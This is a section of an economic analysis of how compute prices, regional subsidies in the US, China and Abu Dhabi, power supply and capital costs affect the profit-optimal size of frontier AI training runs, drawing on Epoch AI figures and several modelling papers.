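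*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) contains the most complete published model of the decision about how large a training run should be. A single company chooses the number of parameters in its language model (the internal values that training adjusts), the amount of training data and the number of tokens, or pieces of text, to sell. Each customer buys only if the language model is good enough for their task, so a better one attracts more customers and fetches a higher price per token. The company pays for the compute to train the language model and to run it.

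Hao and Merrill derive upper limits on the best run size. When the price customers will pay rises with the logarithm of quality, the limit on training spending rises in proportion to compute per dollar, so the limit on operations rises with the square of compute per dollar, as in the β = 0.5 column. In their most generous case, where the price rises in proportion to quality, a 10% cut in the cost of compute raises the limit on operations by about 35%, equivalent to a β of 0.65.

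Their conclusion that developers may already be spending too much is based on a mismatched comparison. They calculate that profitable training spending, in dollars, could grow by at most 4.11 times a year in the logarithmic case, but they compare this limit with the observed growth of 5 times a year in the number of training operations. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, which is within the limit.

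Hao and Merrill also consider a company that has run out of training data. The best model size then depends on the data, not the price of compute, so a subsidy makes the run cheaper without changing its size. Developers can generate more data or train on tasks instead of text, but a real shortage would reduce every figure in the table to zero.

*Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) derives a similar formula starting from energy needs. It compares how fast a model's market value and energy needs rise with its capability. If value rises more slowly than energy needs, the developer picks an intermediate size that depends on the price of power. If value rises at least as fast (β ≥ 1), the developer goes to the frontier once doing so is profitable, and even cheaper power doesn't change that choice.

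Past growth gives another rough check on β. According to Epoch AI, the computing performance that a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If cheaper chips alone explained fivefold growth in run sizes, β would have to be 0.75. But the market for AI also grew enormously, which must account for part of the increase, so the true value is probably lower. This reasoning fails if shortages of chips or money kept earlier runs below their most profitable size. A sensible central value is 0.5 and a high one is 0.8, though both are guesses, mainly about customer demand.

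### Regional totals

The next table totals the support described in earlier sections for the baseline campus and compares it with the yearly cost of $8.15 billion. It assumes β = 0.5. The last two columns show how much larger the best run becomes if developers receive the whole saving, and if they receive only the third that users keep when chip factories have some room to expand.

| Package | $ million a year | Share of yearly cost | Larger run, all passed on | Larger run, a third passed on |
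|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, targeted measures | 718 | 8.8% | 20% | 6% |
| United States, with general measures | 972 | 11.9% | 29% | 8% |
| China, published measures | 80 | 1.0% | 2% | 0.7% |
| China, with reported half-price power | 303 | 3.7% | 8% | 3% |
| Abu Dhabi, efficient gas plant | 184 | 2.3% | 5% | 2% |
| Abu Dhabi, simple gas turbine | 426 | 5.2% | 11% | 4% |

The targeted US measures are the 7% sales tax exemption ($464 million), property tax abatements ($197 million) and a grid upgrade shared with other customers ($57 million). The general measures are the first-year write-off for equipment ($172 million a year over the life of the first set of chips) and the cap on PJM's capacity price ($82 million).

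China's published measures are cheaper land, a low return on grid investment and the waived demand charge, which was due to end in 2025. The next row replaces the waiver with the discount the Financial Times reported, applied to Qingyang's price. The Abu Dhabi rows combine the gap between the tariff and the cost of supply with free land and a low return on the grid.

The property tax rate, the cost of the grid upgrade, the Gulf gas price of $8, the free land in Abu Dhabi and the low returns on grid investment are all guesses. The claim of half-price power in China comes from unnamed sources. The sales tax exemption and the Abu Dhabi tariff are the firmest figures. Including the cost of financing would lower every percentage in the third column by about a sixth.

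The United States has the largest package because its main subsidy is a tax exemption that applies to chips, while China and the Gulf mostly subsidize electricity. But the exemption gives no advantage over countries that refund such taxes to every business. Without it, the two American packages shrink to $254 million and $508 million, close to the Gulf's.

If a third of the saving reaches developers, the targeted American package enlarges the best run by 6%, or about two weeks of normal growth. The result depends far more on β and pass-through than on any single subsidy. If developers received the full saving from the larger American package and β were 0.8, the best run would grow by almost 90%, or nearly five months of normal growth.

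China's total must also make up for a difference in hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares 400-megawatt data centers over three years.

| | China, Huawei systems | United States, Nvidia GB200 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | $2.4 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Hardware | $4.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Electricity | $0.35 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Usable computing capacity | 128,000 petaflops | 248,000 petaflops |

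With staff included, the Chinese site costs a third less than the American one but does about half the computing, so each unit of capacity costs about 30% more. Halving the Chinese site's power bill would still leave each unit about 27% more expensive. ChinaTalk's hardware prices look low: $14 billion per gigawatt for the American site, compared with Epoch AI's $26 billion for servers and networking. Higher hardware prices would make the power discount matter even less.

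### Most of the saving goes to experiments

The formula treats a training run as the only thing a developer buys. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how three developers divided their spending on research and development compute. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total spending from stock market filings and estimated the cost of each final run from its number of operations and the rental price of chips.

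OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs. A 10% cut in the price of compute would therefore have saved about $500 million, enough to double the final runs. OpenAI could instead have kept the final runs the same size and done about 12% more experiments and other research.

Experiments may well be a better use of compute than a larger final training run. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each earlier whole-number generation. The size of a flagship model's final run therefore depends on more than how much compute the company can afford.

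AI companies also use cheaper compute to run models for customers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has separate parameters for how compute is split between training models and running them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A third of the targeted American package would save OpenAI about $1.5 billion if all that compute qualified. That is three times the cost of its final training runs in 2024, but OpenAI would have many other uses for the money.

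### Profit, chips and money

A run can stop growing before it reaches its most profitable size, because the developer lacks the chips and power or can't raise the money. Its actual size is the smallest of three quantities:

- the stopping point, C*
- the chips with power available, times the operations each can do during the run
- the budget, divided by the price of compute

A price cut raises the first and third but not the second. Faster approval raises only the second, and only if there are chips without a site to run them.

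The baseline campus gives a sense of the second limit. Epoch AI finds that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, since a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Over nine months, the whole campus, which can hold about 2 million H100s, would supply 13 billion chip-hours, enough for a run about 53 times the size of Grok 4's. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, runs will reach that size in two and a half years. If the final run got only a tenth of the campus, runs would outgrow that share in about one year.

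Run length has been growing by 1.4 times a year and should reach nine months around 2027. In June 2026 Epoch AI's Ben Cottier found that the record for computing capacity at a single site was doubling every seven months, or growing 3.3 times a year. The two rates multiply to 4.6, close to the observed growth in training compute. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need larger sites, or more sites per run, to stay on the trend, so support that speeds up construction would matter more.

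Suppose a developer's most profitable run in January 2028 is 100 units, but its campus can supply only 60 until a new power line opens in July. If quicker approval brings the line forward to January, the 100-unit run starts six months sooner. The most profitable run is still 100 units, because the approval changes neither the price of compute nor the model's earnings. If the campus could already supply 100 units, the earlier power line would not affect the run.

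A developer at its profit limit may even prefer to wait, because chips improve so quickly that buying the same compute six months earlier costs about 22% more. At β = 0.5, with the same market, the most profitable run is a third smaller at the earlier date.

Getting power early can also be useless if chips are in short supply. Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024.

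The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by 2.5 times a year, half as fast as training runs, so the share of new chips used by frontier runs roughly doubles each year. Epoch AI notes that the leading developers have so far grown by using a larger share of the world's compute, and that total chip production will restrict them more once that share is large. County and state governments cannot relax that limit by issuing permits.

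### When arriving first is worth more

Rivalry can change the profit limit as well as the date. The limit depends on a ÷ p, so an early start that raises a model's earnings by 11% has the same effect as a 10% cut in the price of compute. In the Carnegie model, by contrast, saving a month is worth only about a month's return on the site's value.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Its "takeoff period" starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the developers race and 69 months if they follow a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff.

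In Gan's model, a developer will accept another month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by about 0.083. Impatience and the fact that each developer bears only part of the danger it creates together account for 0.0075 of that, and the contest for leadership accounts for the rest. These figures illustrate how strong rivalry could be rather than measure it, because Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half their compute into research.

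Extra compute has a modest effect in the same model. By Gan's formula, if every developer had 11% more compute, the 18-month period would be about 18 days shorter. A subsidy for one developer would also move it ahead of its rivals, and most of the subsidy's private value would come from that lead. If all governments sped up approvals equally, nobody would gain a lead and the value of arriving first would not rise.

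Compute prices may also affect how careful rival developers are. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), a theoretical study of competing developers, finds that higher compute prices make evenly matched rivals safer only if performance grows faster than safety as developers add resources. It also finds that subsidizing the more productive developer is often better for safety than subsidizing its competitors, and that subsidizing a developer only slightly more safety-conscious than the others often reduces safety.

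### Will electricity decide the AI race?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", partly because of its electricity. He and others argue that AI needs huge amounts of power, and that American supply has barely grown in four decades while China's has soared. They expect Chinese companies to be able to run more chips as a result, and the country with more compute to build the better models.

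In December 2025 Epoch AI replied that American supply was flat because demand was flat. Electricity prices, adjusted for inflation, had hardly changed in twenty years, which is not what a country unable to build power plants would expect to see. Epoch AI assumed that American AI data centers might need 100 gigawatts by 2030 and looked for ways to supply it:

- Two turbine makers, GE Vernova and Siemens, planned to produce over 200 gigawatts of gas turbines between them by 2030, though American customers provided only 20% to 40% of their revenue.
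- Solar installations at the 2024 pace would add 200 gigawatts in five years, equivalent to about 40 gigawatts of steady supply for data centers.
- If data centers reduced their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, by cutting back when demand peaked, the existing grid could serve about 76 gigawatts of them.

Epoch AI argued that companies willing to pay for the chips would also pay for the power, even at triple the price. It expected power shortages to add months to construction, not years. It also expected that China would still lack enough good chips to use its electricity.

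The baseline supports the claim that developers could bear a tripled power price, but not the claim that it would make no difference. Tripling the power bill adds $1.5 billion a year, or 18.5% of the yearly cost, and many runs would still be profitable. However, if the developer paid the full increase, the best run would be 29% smaller at β = 0.5, a setback of about 11 weeks on the trend, and 57% smaller at β = 0.8, a setback of about six months.

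A year later, the evidence mostly favors Epoch AI. The record for IT power at a single site was still doubling every ten months in September 2026. According to Epoch AI, developers can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about two years. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, about eight times that of Guizhou's 50 main data centers combined. Guizhou has plenty of cheap power, so a lack of electricity can't be holding it back.

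Records describe the fastest projects, though, and typical projects have done less well. PJM's auction for 2027 fell short of its reliability target, and dozens of places have voted to restrict data centers. Flexible demand has also been harder to arrange than to calculate. FERC rejected PJM's plan for emergency cuts, which removed one way to get flexible demand on the country's largest grid. AI companies can outbid other buyers for turbines, but that raises the price of power, which makes the 29% relevant again.

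Huang's argument would be stronger if China had plenty of good domestic chips. Its companies would then face the same limit as American ones, and a grid that can connect more sites would be a real advantage. For now, more electricity mainly lets China run less efficient chips.

### When margins are thin

An analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues in November 2025 that anyone with power available for chips would find demand, "whatever the power costs". That holds while computing is very profitable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that power costs matter more when margins are thin, while taxes on profit matter more when profits are high. The table uses invented revenues to apply this to the owner of the baseline campus, whose costs are $8.15 billion a year before financing.

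| Yearly revenue | Profit at the ordinary power price | Profit with half-price power | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $11.85 billion | $12.23 billion | 3% |
| $12 billion | $3.85 billion | $4.23 billion | 10% |
| $9 billion | $0.85 billion | $1.23 billion | 44% |

At $8 billion of revenue, half-price power would turn a loss into a profit. The stopping-point formula also shows that price matters more when margins are thin. At the best run size, compute costs equal a share β of earnings, and the remaining 1 − β is profit. A developer with a β of 0.8 keeps 20%, and its best run size responds much more strongly to price than that of a developer that keeps half. Gui and Dai find that competition reduces margins and makes developers more sensitive to the cost of energy.

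Profit margins on frontier models could shrink if cheaper models become good enough for most customers. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) projects that frontier runs will cost $18 billion to $38 billion by 2030, while matching the previous frontier will cost about $5 million. Only a minority of customers would then need the best model. The study warns that investors may be financing data centers as if nearly all customers would need it.

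*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses scaling laws to compare a developer whose budget grows by a factor of 3.57 each year with one that always spends $1,000. The richer developer pulls ahead at first, but diminishing returns eventually narrow the gap in error between them. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress at the frontier comes mainly from more compute, so a developer that wants to stay in front has to keep buying more. If both are right, staying ahead will cost more and more while the lead becomes less valuable.

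In the formula, a is smaller when a lead is less valuable. If expected earnings fell by 20%, the best run at β = 0.5 would be 36% smaller. The targeted American package would offset only about 4 percentage points of that reduction if a third of it were passed on.

The cost of capital can matter just as much. When shares in AI companies fall, investors want a higher return on new capital, and a builder that spends more than its business brings in has to raise money from them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Morgan Stanley forecast of $2.9 trillion in data center spending through 2029, of which the large cloud companies would pay about $1.4 trillion from their own cash flow. Lenders and other investors would have to supply the rest. Some builders, such as Oracle, already rely mainly on debt.

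Each extra percentage point on the cost of capital adds about $265 million a year to the cost of the baseline campus, so an increase of 2.7 points would cancel the entire targeted American package. Higher memory prices could have a similar effect. The *Memory Scarcity* study assumes that the cost of computing improves by 25% a year in its main scenario but only 10% in a shortage. After one year, a shortage would make compute at least 14% more expensive than in the main scenario.

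When a developer's budget is fixed, a 10% price cut lets it buy 11% more compute, regardless of how customers respond to better models (β). A loan guarantee could increase its budget by far more than 11%. Support is therefore most likely to change what companies build when margins are thin and money is scarce, but that is also when taxpayers are most likely to end up backing a project that never pays for itself.
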